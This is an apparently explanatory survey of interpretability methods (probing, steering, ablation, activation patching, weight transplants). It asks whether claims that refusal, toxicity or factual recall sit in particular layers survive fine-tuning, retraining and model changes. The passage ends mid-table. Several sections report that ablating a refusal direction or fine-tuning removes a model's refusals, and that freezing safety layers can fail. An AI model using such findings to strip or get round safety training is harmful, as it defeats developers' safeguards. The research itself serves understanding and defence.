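# Do claims that a behaviour lives in particular layers survive model changes?

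## Layers, and the ways of locating a behaviour in them

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes each token by passing the text so far through a stack of processing steps called layers. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how such networks work inside, often report that a behaviour sits in particular layers of a model. For example, they might place its refusals of dangerous requests in a middle band and its knowledge of facts somewhat earlier. Such a report, called a localization claim, rests on measurements of one model. It may not hold after developers retrain the model from a new random starting point, adjust it to new tasks, compress it, or replace it with a model of another size or from another family (one developer's line of related models, such as Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen).

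Whether a behaviour still depends on the same layers after a model changes matters to a developer who wants the model to keep refusing harmful requests. *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* located a few adjacent middle layers that a model needs to tell malicious queries from normal ones, and proposed freezing them during any further training. A customer might then train the model on company data, a kind of customization that *RefusalGuard* (2026) describes as increasingly common and as weakening refusal. Freezing the layers works if refusal still depends on them after the update, but fails if changes to the other layers can undo refusal. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports failures of that kind.

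### The transformer and its layers

Nearly every large language model in use is a transformer. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes that vector through a series of layers. Each layer takes in the vector and adds something to it. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. A layer has two parts. The attention part consists of several attention heads working in parallel, and it moves information between tokens, so that the vector for a pronoun can include information about what the pronoun refers to. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) part transforms each token's vector separately.

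Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the work of one layer as a sum:

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

Here $i$ is the token and $l$ is the layer. The layer receives the vector $h_i^{(l-1)}$, and $a_i^{(l)}$ and $m_i^{(l)}$ are its attention and MLP outputs. Layer 0, the first layer, receives the token's embedding, which is the model's initial vector for that token. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) applies the same equation to GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models, which is why researchers can run one experiment on all of them.

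Each layer only adds to the vector it receives, so the vector at any depth is a running total. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) counts $2l+1$ contributions in the vector that enters layer $l$, or 29 at layer 14: the embedding, plus an attention output and an MLP output from every earlier layer. A property that is readable at layer 14 may have been added at layer 3. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) therefore distinguishes the residual state, which is the total, from the module update, which is what one attention or MLP part has just added.

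Some claims locate a behaviour in individual neurons within an MLP. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, write an MLP's output as the sum of its neurons' contributions, $\sum_i m_i \mathbf{v}_i$, where (in this formula only) $i$ counts neurons. Each neuron has a fixed value vector $\mathbf{v}_i$, which the model scales by a number $m_i$ that depends on the input. A "toxic neuron" is one whose value vector points towards toxic words.

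The same layer number can mark different relative positions in models of different depth. Relative depth, the layer number divided by the number of layers, makes them comparable. Layer 15 is at 0.31 in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, 0.47 in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32, and 0.94 in Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16. Papers also differ by one layer in what they call the state at layer $l$. Meng and colleagues use it for the vector after the layer has added its output, whereas Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, use it for the vector entering the layer.

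### Base models, assistants and compressed copies

Developers build a model in stages. Pretraining adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine what each layer computes, so that it predicts the next token across a very large body of text. This produces a base model, which continues text and seldom refuses a request. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, usually through supervised training on example answers followed by methods that favour the answers people prefer. Fine-tuning is the general term for training an existing model further on a smaller body of data, and anyone who has the weights can do it. Quantization saves memory by rounding the weights to lower precision, for instance from 16 bits each to 4, which changes their values slightly.

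### Refusal, toxicity and factuality as researchers measure them

A model's refusal rate is the share of prompts it declines to answer. Researchers want this rate to be high on harmful prompts and low on harmless ones, so they measure both. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, used 100 prompts of each sort and counted an answer as a refusal if it opened with a phrase such as "I can't". The base version of Llama-3.1-8B refused 21% of the harmful prompts and the finished assistant version refused 98%, while both refused almost none of the harmless ones. The harmless prompts in *XSTest* (2023) are harder because most resemble harmful ones, and Llama 2, in one set-up, fully refused 38% of them and partly refused another 21.6%. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) reports four rates, one for each combination of harmful or harmless content and plain or adversarial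 wording, because an intervention may respond to a prompt's style when the researcher meant to test its content.

Phrase matching misses many refusals. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) compared it with human labels on 200 responses from 32 models. Of the responses the phrase list flagged, 93% were refusals, but it missed 41 of the 94 real refusals, mostly ones in indirect language. Trained classifiers do better. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the WildGuard classifier agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 89.5% of responses to XSTest. Refusal scores also differ from safety scores. Lee and colleagues applied both to 91,090 outputs and found that they conflicted on 9,653. In 92% of those conflicts, the safety classifier rated the output safe although it contained no refusal phrase. For example, a response that changes the subject or gives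 a warning can count as safe but not as a refusal. Two experiments that differ only in the scorer can therefore locate "refusal" in different layers.

Researchers usually measure toxicity by having a classifier score the model's continuation of a prompt. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) established the standard form. The model generates 25 continuations of each prompt, a classifier scores each from 0 to 1, and the researcher reports the average of each prompt's highest score and the probability that at least one continuation reaches 0.5. Yang and colleagues scored one continuation per prompt with a different classifier, Detoxify. By that measure, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.496 before direct preference optimization (DPO), a post-training method, and 0.241 after it.

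The most common toxicity classifier has been Perspective API, a free service from the Google subsidiary Jigsaw. Jigsaw defines toxicity as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" likely to make people leave a discussion. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, report that Jigsaw retrained the classifier without announcing every change. When other researchers rescored the same set of prompts with a later version, the number labelled toxic fell by 49%, and a published ranking of 37 models changed order. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service ends on December 31, 2026. Anyone who later repeats an older toxicity experiment on a newer model will also have to change the scorer, and could mistake the effect of one change for the effect of the other. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* already uses a language model to judge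 whether a continuation is toxic.

Factuality covers two abilities that researchers test separately. One is factual recall, which means completing a true fact. Meng and colleagues treat a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, give the model the first two ("The Space Needle is in downtown"), and record the probability of the third ("Seattle"). Choe and colleagues ran their tests on 100 facts that the model could already complete, since a fact the model lacks can't be located in it.

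In this literature, truthfulness means separating true statements from false ones. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, built sets of simple statements to study this, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]", along with negated versions and comparisons of numbers. A method meant to detect true statements could instead detect likely ones. In the plain city statements, truth had a correlation of 0.85 with the probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to the text. In the negated statements, the correlation was −0.63. For example, the most likely country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France, which makes the statement false. A method that succeeds on both sets has therefore found something other than likelihood. Neither set tests whether the model will assert the truth in conversation.

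### Reading a property from the activations

Activations are the vectors that a model computes while it processes a text, as opposed to the weights, which stay the same from one text to the next. The simplest way to look for a property in them is a probe. The researcher runs the model on texts with known labels, saves the vectors at one layer, and trains a simple classifier to predict the label. Yang and colleagues trained a toxicity probe of the form

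$$P(\text{toxic}) = \sigma(\mathbf{w}\cdot\bar{\mathbf{x}} + b)$$

where $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$ is the last layer's residual vector averaged over the tokens of a comment, $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ are what the probe learns, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. On comments held back from training, it was right more than 91% of the time in all four of their models. Repeating the procedure at every layer gives a curve of accuracy against depth, and the peak of the curve becomes the location. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) tried four kinds of truth probe and saw accuracy peak in the middle layers across its models and datasets.

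A high score shows that the information is present in the vector, but the model may not use it. The probe may also be relying on something as shallow as vocabulary. Lee and colleagues trained a classifier to tell harmful from benign prompts using only the words in them, not the model's activations. It scored 0.83 to 0.85, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

A second technique looks for a direction, a vector along which the property varies. The researcher takes a set $A$ of texts that have the property and a set $B$ that lack it, averages the activations over each set at the same layer and token position, and subtracts:

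$$\mathbf{d}^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{s\in A} h^{(l)}(s)\;-\;\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{s\in B} h^{(l)}(s)$$

This is the difference-in-means direction. It is a truth direction if $A$ contains true statements and $B$ false ones, and a candidate refusal direction if they contain harmful and harmless requests. For example, if a model's vectors had two numbers each, and the true statements averaged (3, 1) and the false ones (1, 1), the direction would be (2, 0). The second number doesn't contribute to it because it is the same in both averages.

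Marks and Tegmark give a reason to prefer this plain subtraction to the weights of a trained probe. Suppose truth varies along one direction and an unrelated feature, such as topic, varies along another that is not at right angles to it. Logistic regression, the usual way to train a probe, finds a direction tilted away from the topic direction because the tilt separates the examples more cleanly. This direction classifies well but differs from the one along which truth varies. In their experiments, the two methods classified about equally accurately, but the difference-in-means direction had more influence on the model's output.

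The formula gives a separate direction for every layer and token position, so the researcher has to choose among them. Arditi and colleagues tested the candidates and chose the one that had the strongest effect on refusal with the least disturbance to everything else. The "refusal layer" found this way is the layer where a direction works best for controlling refusal.

### Intervening on the activations

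To find out whether the model uses a direction, researchers change that direction and watch the output. Steering adds or subtracts a multiple of the direction in the residual stream. Du and colleagues steered the base version of Llama-3.1-8B with a truth direction and moved its TRUE or FALSE verdicts on city statements 83% of the way to the opposite extreme. Steering can also damage the text, and a drop in a behaviour is evidence about location only if the model still works otherwise. When Yang and colleagues subtracted their toxicity probe from the last layer of the same model, the toxicity score fell from 0.496 to 0.335, but the model also became markedly worse at predicting ordinary Wikipedia text.

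Ablation removes something, such as a direction, to test whether the behaviour depends on it. Arditi and colleagues found, in each of 13 chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, one direction whose removal suppressed refusal and whose addition made the model refuse harmless requests. Erasing a direction throughout the network shows that the behaviour depends on it, but does not show which layers produced that direction. Testing the role of particular layers requires removing those layers' own contributions. Choe and colleagues did this for factual recall by setting the attention or MLP updates of five consecutive layers to zero at the last token of the subject, then sliding the five-layer window up the model. Any such result should be compared with the same intervention on an equal number of other layers, since removing any five layers may do harm.

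Activation patching works the other way round and restores a behaviour after the researcher has disrupted it. Causal tracing, the form that Meng and colleagues used for facts, takes three runs. In the clean run the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown", predicts "Seattle", and the researcher saves all the activations. In the corrupted run the researcher adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, and the prediction usually fails. The restored run repeats the corrupted one, except that at a single token and layer the researcher puts back the vector from the clean run and lets the model compute onwards from there. Two differences in the probability of the correct word $o$ summarize the outcome:

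$$\text{TE} = P_{\text{clean}}(o) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(o), \qquad \text{IE} = P_{\text{restored}}(o) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(o)$$

The total effect (TE) is how much the corruption lowers the probability of the correct answer, and the indirect effect (IE) is how much of that probability restoring one vector recovers. Over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the total effect averaged 18.6 percentage points, and restoring the layer 15 vector at the last token of the subject recovered 8.7 of them. Because that vector accumulates the outputs of every layer up to that point, Meng and colleagues also restored MLP outputs and attention outputs separately, each across several adjacent layers at once. On the same token, the MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and the attention outputs only 1.6. This difference is their main evidence for the claim that middle-layer MLPs recall facts.

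An example from *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) shows the arithmetic. The clean prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in". The corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in", swaps in another landmark instead of adding noise. The figures below are invented for illustration. The logit difference is the model's raw score for "Paris" minus its raw score for "Rome", before the model converts scores into probabilities.

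| Run | P("Paris") | Indirect effect | Logit difference | Share restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.60 | – | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| Corrupted | 0.05 | – | −2.0 | 0.00 |
| Layer 5 restored | 0.07 | 0.02 | −1.4 | 0.10 |
| Layer 15 restored | 0.40 | 0.35 | 2.5 | 0.75 |
| Layer 30 restored | 0.13 | 0.08 | −0.5 | 0.25 |

The last column follows Zhang and Nanda's normalization. For layer 15, the patch gains 2.5 − (−2.0) = 4.5 over the corrupted run, out of a possible 4.0 − (−2.0) = 6.0, and 4.5 / 6.0 = 0.75. All three patches are on the last token of the landmark's name. A researcher would conclude that the vector there carries the decisive information at layer 15. By layer 30, attention has copied most of that information to the end of the sentence, so a patch on the name comes too late. The choice of measure matters a little even here, because in probabilities layer 15 restores 0.35 of a possible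 0.55, or 64%. In real models the choice of corruption can matter far more. Zhang and Nanda show that a clear peak in GPT-2 XL nearly disappears when they swap names instead of adding noise.

Patching can also copy vectors from one model into another of the same shape. Lee and colleagues ran the same text through an intact model and a fine-tuned copy that had stopped refusing, and replaced the copy's vectors at one layer with the intact model's. As they moved the patch to higher layers, refusal returned abruptly at a certain depth. They define the transition depth as the shallowest measured layer at which the patch restores at least half of the refusal that can be restored.

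### Transplanting weights

All these interventions act on activations, but weights can also be transplanted from one model to another. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) copied selected weights from a safety-trained model into a counterpart with the same architecture but without that training, then counted refusals on harmful and benign prompts. In one pair, both built on Qwen, transplanting all MLP weights produced refusals on 27 of 30 harmful prompts from the AdvBench collection, while transplanting all attention weights produced refusals on 10. To narrow down the location, they transplanted MLP weights in blocks of four layers, first one block at a time and then in combination.

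A transplant gives direct evidence of where training stored a behaviour, while patching gives evidence only through effects on a particular text. The refusal counts are rough because Zong and colleagues kept at most 30 prompts per test, and only those that the safety-trained model refused and its counterpart answered. A failed transplant is also hard to interpret because the hybrid combines weights that were never trained together. A block may produce no refusals because it holds nothing relevant or because the layers around it do not supply the input it needs. Zong and colleagues saw signs of such interaction in five of their six searches, where adding another block from the safety-trained model at some point lowered the number of refusals.

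## What "lives in a layer" can mean, and what counts as surviving a change

A probe, a patch, an ablation and a weight transplant each test something different, yet researchers often report the results in the same words. The sentence "refusal lives in layer 14" can stand for any of five claims:

- Readable: the activations at layer 14 reveal whether the model will refuse.
- Sufficient: restoring layer 14 in a disrupted run brings refusal back.
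- Necessary: removing layer 14's contribution stops refusal.
- Stored: the weights of layer 14 hold what training taught the model about refusing.
- Editable: layer 14 is the best place to change how the model refuses.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers. About half were worded so that they could be read as claiming more than their methods supported. In the paper's worked example, refusal, a successful probe supports only the claim that refusal can be read from a layer. If changing the layer's activations changes refusal, a researcher can claim that effect for the conditions tested, but not that the layer is the only mechanism or that the effect will hold for new jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusal).

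### How the five claims come apart

Information can be readable at a layer and disappear soon afterwards. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured the cosine similarity between the vectors that neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Qwen2, it averaged about −0.2, so a layer tends to cancel part of what the previous one added. A probe at layer 14 may therefore pick up something that layer 15 removes.

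A patch can also succeed through a route that the model does not normally use. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) describes a case from earlier work by Makelov and colleagues, who patched a direction with two parts. One part varied with the concept but had no connection to the output, and the other could affect the output but was normally dormant. Patching the combined direction changed the answer by passing the signal from the first part to the second, which does not happen in the unpatched model.

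*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses an invented circuit to show how a component can be necessary for a behaviour without being sufficient. A model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in layer 0 copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in layer 1 responds to the pair by raising the score of "Prize". Corrupting the head's output breaks the completion, so the head is necessary. But it is not sufficient. If the model is run on random words and only the head's output is replaced with its output from the "Nobel Peace" run, the model does not produce "Prize", because "Peace" is still missing. Replacing the neuron's output in the same way does produce "Prize", so the neuron is sufficient. The computation still doesn't all happen in layer 1, because the neuron's output from the "Nobel Peace" run depends on what the head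 copied in layer 0.

A component can pass the tests for readable and necessary, and repair the damage when restored, without carrying the content that a researcher ascribes to it. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, found a small set of heads in Qwen2.5-7B whose removal damaged clock-time arithmetic far more than other tasks. Restoring the leading head's clean activations over the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. If those activations stood for "add", moving them from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt should have pushed the model towards adding. The log-probability of the addition prompt's answer did rise, by 1.209, but it rose by 1.338 in a control where both prompts required the same operation, so the head was moving general context from one prompt to the other.

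Where a behaviour is stored is a separate question, because it may have no weights of its own. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments on text that models had memorized word for word. More than half of the interventions that reproduced memorized tokens relied only on components used for language modelling in general. Deleting those weights to remove one passage would also damage much of what the model does with other text.

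Readability also does not identify a good place to edit. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) studied models trained so that their units respond selectively, and measured how much an edit to one unit disturbed unrelated output. Edits stayed contained when the unit was active on few inputs and switched on sharply. Units whose output translated into a nameable word tended to be slightly worse places to edit. Whether causal tracing chooses better places is a separate dispute.

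### Two layers that can each do the job

A toy model with invented numbers shows how redundancy can make a layer sufficient but not necessary. Layers 10 and 20 each add 3 units of a refusal signal to the residual stream on a harmful request, and none on a harmless one. The model refuses if the total reaches a threshold. Neither layer's contribution depends on the other's.

| Run | Total signal | Refuses at threshold 2 | Refuses at threshold 5 |
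|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 3 + 3 = 6 | yes | yes |
| Harmful, layer 10's output removed | 0 + 3 = 3 | yes | no |
| Harmful, layer 20's output removed | 3 + 0 = 3 | yes | no |
| Harmful, both removed | 0 | no | no |
| Harmless request | 0 | no | no |
| Harmless, layer 10's output patched in from the harmful run | 3 + 0 = 3 | yes | no |
| Harmless, layer 20's output patched in from the harmful run | 0 + 3 = 3 | yes | no |

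At threshold 2, each layer is sufficient and neither is necessary. A researcher who only ablates single layers would conclude that refusal lives in neither, while one who only patches would conclude that it lives in both. At threshold 5, each layer is necessary but not sufficient, so these conclusions reverse. Heimersheim and Nanda compare the two arrangements to OR and AND gates. A researcher can find both inputs of an OR gate by patching clean activations into a corrupted run, and both inputs of an AND gate by patching corrupted activations into a clean run.

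If the researcher instead copies the whole residual vector after layer 20, the copy includes layer 10's contribution, so the total is 6 and the model refuses at either threshold.

Now suppose that fine-tuning weakens layer 10's contribution from 3 to 1 and the threshold is 2. The total is 4, so the model still refuses harmful requests and passes a test of its behaviour. But removing layer 20 now leaves only 1, which ends refusal, while removing layer 10 leaves 3, so the model still refuses. A researcher using ablation would place refusal in layer 20, even though fine-tuning changed only layer 10.

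### Self-repair in real models

Both layers of the toy model always contribute, but in real models a later component may increase its contribution only after an earlier one fails. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reduces this to a sum, $y = x + f$, in which $x$ is the main component and $f$ is the backup. Normally $x$ equals the input $u$ and $f$ is 0, so the output $y$ is $u$. Whenever $x$ differs from $u$, $f$ becomes $u$. If a researcher sets $x$ to 0, the output is therefore still $u$. Ablation would make the main component look unimportant, and inspecting the backup in the intact model would show an output of 0.

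McGrath and colleagues looked for this in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 prompts that call for a fact. They removed each layer's attention output in turn by substituting the output from other prompts, then compared the layer's direct and total effects. The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to the score of the model's preferred next word. The total effect is how far that score falls after the removal, once all later layers have reacted. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though removing a layer would be expected to also harm whatever depends on it. In one example, removing layer 18's attention output caused layer 20's attention to contribute much more. Late MLPs, which usually lower the preferred word's score, also lowered it less. Around the middle of the network, these reactions restored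 about 70% of the loss. At that rate, a layer that adds 3 points to the score would seem to add only 0.9 in an ablation.

Some of this repair happens because components that normally suppress an output suppress it less. In GPT-2 Small, three heads copy a name from earlier in the sentence to the output, and two later "negative" heads normally lower that name's score. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes to these two negative heads 39% of the repair that follows the removal of the three copying heads. Patrawala and colleagues saw a related reaction between neighbouring layers. When they subtracted one layer's contribution from the next layer's input, the next layer stopped opposing that contribution and began to write part of it back, most strongly in early layers. They caution that such an extreme intervention puts the model in states that do not arise in normal use.

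It is not clear why models have backups for failures that never happen in use. An earlier explanation was dropout, a training technique that switches off parts of the network at random, but the Chinchilla model was trained without it. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that ordinary training may occasionally break components and so favour robustness.

### A ladder of survival

Whether a localization claim survives a change to the model depends on what has to stay the same. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, lists five ways mechanisms in two models might correspond: their function, their position, when they form during training, how they connect to other components, and where they lie in weight space. For claims about layers, a scale of six levels, from the exact place to the practical effect, is more useful.

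| What stays the same | What a user may then do |
|---|---|
| Layer number | Reuse a tool set to that layer, such as a probe or a list of layers to freeze |
| Relative depth | Begin a new search at the scaled layer, for example near layer 7 of 16 after finding layer 14 of 32 |
| Profile of effects over layers | Decide how many layers to cover, and expect little from the rest |
| Kind of component | Limit the search to MLPs, say, or to one type of attention head |
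| Algorithm, in other components | Reuse the explanation, but locate the components again |
| Effect of an intervention, compared with a matched control | Use the intervention on the kinds of input tested, even without an explanation |

A claim about where a behaviour lives can fail by layer number but hold by relative depth. Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, looked for the head that matters most in indirect object identification, a standard test in which the model completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In three sizes of Pythia, a family of open research models, this head was in layer 8 of 12, layer 12 of 24 and layer 16 of 32. Venkatesh describes it as moving deeper as the models grow, but its relative depth was 0.67, 0.50 and 0.50, so it stayed the same between the two larger models. In Qwen2.5, the head was in layer 23 of 24 in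 the smallest model and layer 0 of 28 in the two larger ones, so neither measure would have predicted its location in the larger models from the smallest. These locations are rough, since Venkatesh scored each head on only 20 sentences.

The profile holds more information than the peak. Two models might both peak at relative depth 0.5, one sharply and the other with nearly equal effects across half its layers. Freezing three layers would cover most of the effect in the first model and little of it in the second.

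Success on the last rung requires a control. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) removed five attention heads from OLMo 1B, an open model from another family, and the model's accuracy at continuing sequences such as the days of the week fell by 81 percentage points. But removing random heads from the same layers also lowered accuracy, by 57.5 points on average. The chosen heads were in layer 0, where damage disrupts the processing of any input.

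### An algorithm that outlasted its components

The best-known finding that holds on one rung and fails on others comes from *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024). Tigges, Hanna and colleagues tracked Pythia models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters through 300 billion tokens of pretraining on four simple tasks: indirect object identification, choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, completing a span of years with a later year, and making a verb agree with its subject. At each saved stage of training, they searched for the model's circuit, the smallest set of connected heads and MLPs that reached at least 80% of the whole model's performance on the task.

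The heads in these circuits changed even while performance held steady. In the 160-million-parameter model, a head in layer 4 began copying names to the output after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at 30 billion. Near the end of training, the layer 5 head that had been the main one for finding the next item in a sequence lost that function, while a head in layer 11 took it up. The model has 12 layers, so the function moved from relative depth 0.42 to 0.92.

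For indirect object identification, Tigges and colleagues also tested whether the algorithm had changed. In their account, some heads first detect that a name has occurred twice. S-inhibition heads then pass this on so that later heads ignore the repeated name. Finally, name-mover heads copy the remaining name, helped by heads that suppress the repeated one. They scored each of these three steps by blocking the signal between the relevant heads and comparing the damage with the damage from blocking every head that could have supplied the signal. The scores were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the final step. They stayed stable through training and remained high in larger models, though the smallest model tested lacked one type of head that the others used. Someone who knew the algorithm from one stage of training could therefore expect it at another, but would have to locate the heads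 again.

Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks were easy enough for small models, that all the models came from one family and shared their training data, and that none had been fine-tuned. Biderman and colleagues conclude that a statement such as "neuron 347 in layer 8 detects indirect objects" describes a model at the wrong level. Tigges and colleagues tracked heads and whole MLPs, not single neurons, but the point also applies to heads.

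Later evidence from other families is less favourable to the algorithm. Xu ran the same test sentence type on three models with about a billion active parameters each, removing one type of head at a time:

| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 90.4% | 87.8% | 58.6% |
| Previous-token heads | −82 points | +6 | +26 |
| Name-mover heads | +7 | −17 | −18 |
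| S-inhibition heads | −33 | −32 | +1 |

The type of head that mattered most differed in all three models. For OLMo's S-inhibition heads and OLMoE's name movers, the damage far exceeded the average from random heads in the same layers (6.6 and 0.5 points, respectively). So the claim failed across model families even at the level of which kind of component matters.

The Pythia column also seems to conflict with the results of Tigges and colleagues, who found name movers throughout that family. Redundancy may explain part of the conflict. Removing Pythia's name movers alone did not reduce performance, but removing them together with the S-inhibition heads lowered performance by 53 points, 20 more than removing the S-inhibition heads alone, and made the model rank the wrong name above the right one. The two papers also selected and disabled heads in different ways, so their results do not settle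 whether the algorithm is the same.

### From model A to model B

Whether a behaviour's location in model A carries over to model B depends on what Joshi and colleagues call transportability, the conditions under which a causal finding in one setting holds in another. Inferring that it does requires at least five premises, and different changes to a model cast doubt on different premises.

1. The experiment on model A supports the claim in question, whether that is readable, sufficient, necessary, stored or editable. No change to the model affects this premise, but a change of method or scorer can.
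2. The located layers of A have counterparts in B. This is safe if B is a fine-tuned or quantized copy of A, or the same design trained from another seed, because the number and order of the layers stay the same. A change of size or family threatens it, and matching layers by relative depth is then only a convention.
3. B produces the behaviour by the same mechanism. A change of family is the most obvious threat, as Xu's results show. A new seed or different post-training could also lead to another mechanism.
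4. That mechanism occupies the corresponding layers in B. Further pretraining can move it, as it moved the sequence head in Pythia. So can a new seed: Trott found that heads attending to the previous token formed in layer 3 or layer 4 of the smallest Pythia model, depending on the seed.
5. The main route and its backups contribute in the same proportions. Fine-tuning threatens this premise even when the behaviour looks unchanged, as in the toy model. Quantization could threaten it too, since small changes in every layer may leave a barely sufficient route too weak.

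Repeating the experiment on model B, with a matched control, makes premises 2 to 5 unnecessary.

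## How far a location moves when only the method changes

Two research groups can apply the same general technique to the same model, choose different but reasonable settings, and report different layers for the same behaviour. If the groups had studied different models, their disagreement would look like a difference between the models. Any claim that a location has moved therefore needs a baseline measurement of how much the reported location varies with these settings on a single unchanged model.

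### Choices that shift the peak in activation patching

A researcher who patches activations has to decide how to corrupt the prompt, how to score the recovery and how many layers to restore at once. Zhang and Nanda varied all three for factual recall in GPT-2 XL, restoring MLP outputs at the last token of the subject. The middle-layer peak in recovery was two to five times higher when they corrupted the prompt with noise than when they swapped in a different subject, where it nearly disappeared.

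They suspect that noise damages more than the fact, because the model never received noisy embeddings in training. Their evidence, which they call tentative, comes from indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small. On clean prompts, the name-mover heads gave 0.58 of their attention to the name they should copy. A swap preserved this pattern with the names exchanged, but noise split the attention between the two names, 0.26 to 0.21. Restoring the S-inhibition heads recovered all of the lost logit difference after a swap, but only about half of it after noise. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, however, swaps rather than noise gave the sharper peak.

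The scoring metric affects how strongly the evidence supports the claim that models recall facts at the last token of the subject. Zhang and Nanda added up the effects over all layers and divided the total at the subject's last token by the total at its middle tokens. With swaps, the ratio was 4.33 when they measured probability and 1.22 when they measured logit difference. With noise, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the middle tokens mattered more under logit difference.

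Restoring several layers together also exaggerates a peak. The peak from a five-layer window was 1.75 times the sum of the five separate effects, and the peak from single layers was fairly weak. Zhang and Nanda recommend using swaps, measuring logit difference, and testing single layers before windows. The direction of the test can also matter, since restoring and severing tests give conflicting locations for fact recall in Qwen models.

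### A circuit as a statistical estimate

Software that searches for circuits involves more choices. It scores every edge, meaning a connection through which one component reads another's output, and keeps the edges that matter most. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat the resulting circuit as an estimate from a sample:

$$\hat{\mu}_e = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} S(e, x_i, \tilde{x}_i), \qquad C = \mathcal{A}(\{\hat{\mu}_e\}, \Lambda)$$

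Here $S$ is the change in the model's output on prompt $x_i$ when edge $e$ carries its value from the corrupted prompt $\tilde{x}_i$. The average over $n$ prompts, $\hat{\mu}_e$, estimates the edge's importance. The selection rule $\mathcal{A}$, with settings $\Lambda$, turns these averages into the circuit $C$. A new sample of prompts shifts the averages, and a small shift can push an edge across the cut-off.

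In GPT-2 Small, the standard deviation of an edge's exact score across prompts was about half the mean. Exact scores are slow to compute, so most searches approximate them from gradients. With that approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

Méloux and colleagues compared whole circuits using the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. For example, two circuits of 20 edges that share 10 have an overlap of 10/30, or 0.33. They resampled the prompts 100 times and repeated the search each time, for GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.2-1B and its Instruct version. The overlap averaged 0.561, ranging from 1.00 for GPT-2 Small on subject-verb agreement to 0.33 for the Instruct model on completing a span of years. They tentatively propose 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable, and only one of the eight combinations of model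 and task they report reaches it. Changing the settings while keeping the data fixed could change the circuit even more. On the year task, one of seven configurations gave the Instruct model a circuit whose overlap with the median circuit was 0.086.

Some of this instability may come from searches that failed to find a circuit that reproduces the behaviour, since the circuits they return are poor evidence of where the behaviour is located. On subject-verb agreement, the circuits from resampled data gave a different answer from the full model on at least 75% of prompts for the Llama models, compared with 8% for GPT-2 Small.

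The wording of the prompts also affects which circuit is found. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found a circuit for each of 1,000 subject-verb prompts in GPT-2 Small. The circuits fell into two groups according to the sentence template, with almost no overlap between the groups. Méloux and colleagues found an average overlap of 0.799 after paraphrasing, but they averaged over whole datasets to find each circuit, which can hide differences between single prompts.

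### Thousands of analyses of one model

Edge overlap can exaggerate how far a location moves, because two circuits may share few edges and still occupy the same layers. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured the layers directly. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document how those systems work, and Mahale tested whether two competent analysts would file compatible statements about one model. The model was GPT-2 Small and the task was indirect object identification. Mahale combined seven analytic choices, taking every option from a published implementation:

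| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Objective used to score edges | 7 |
| What replaces the signal on a removed edge | 7 |
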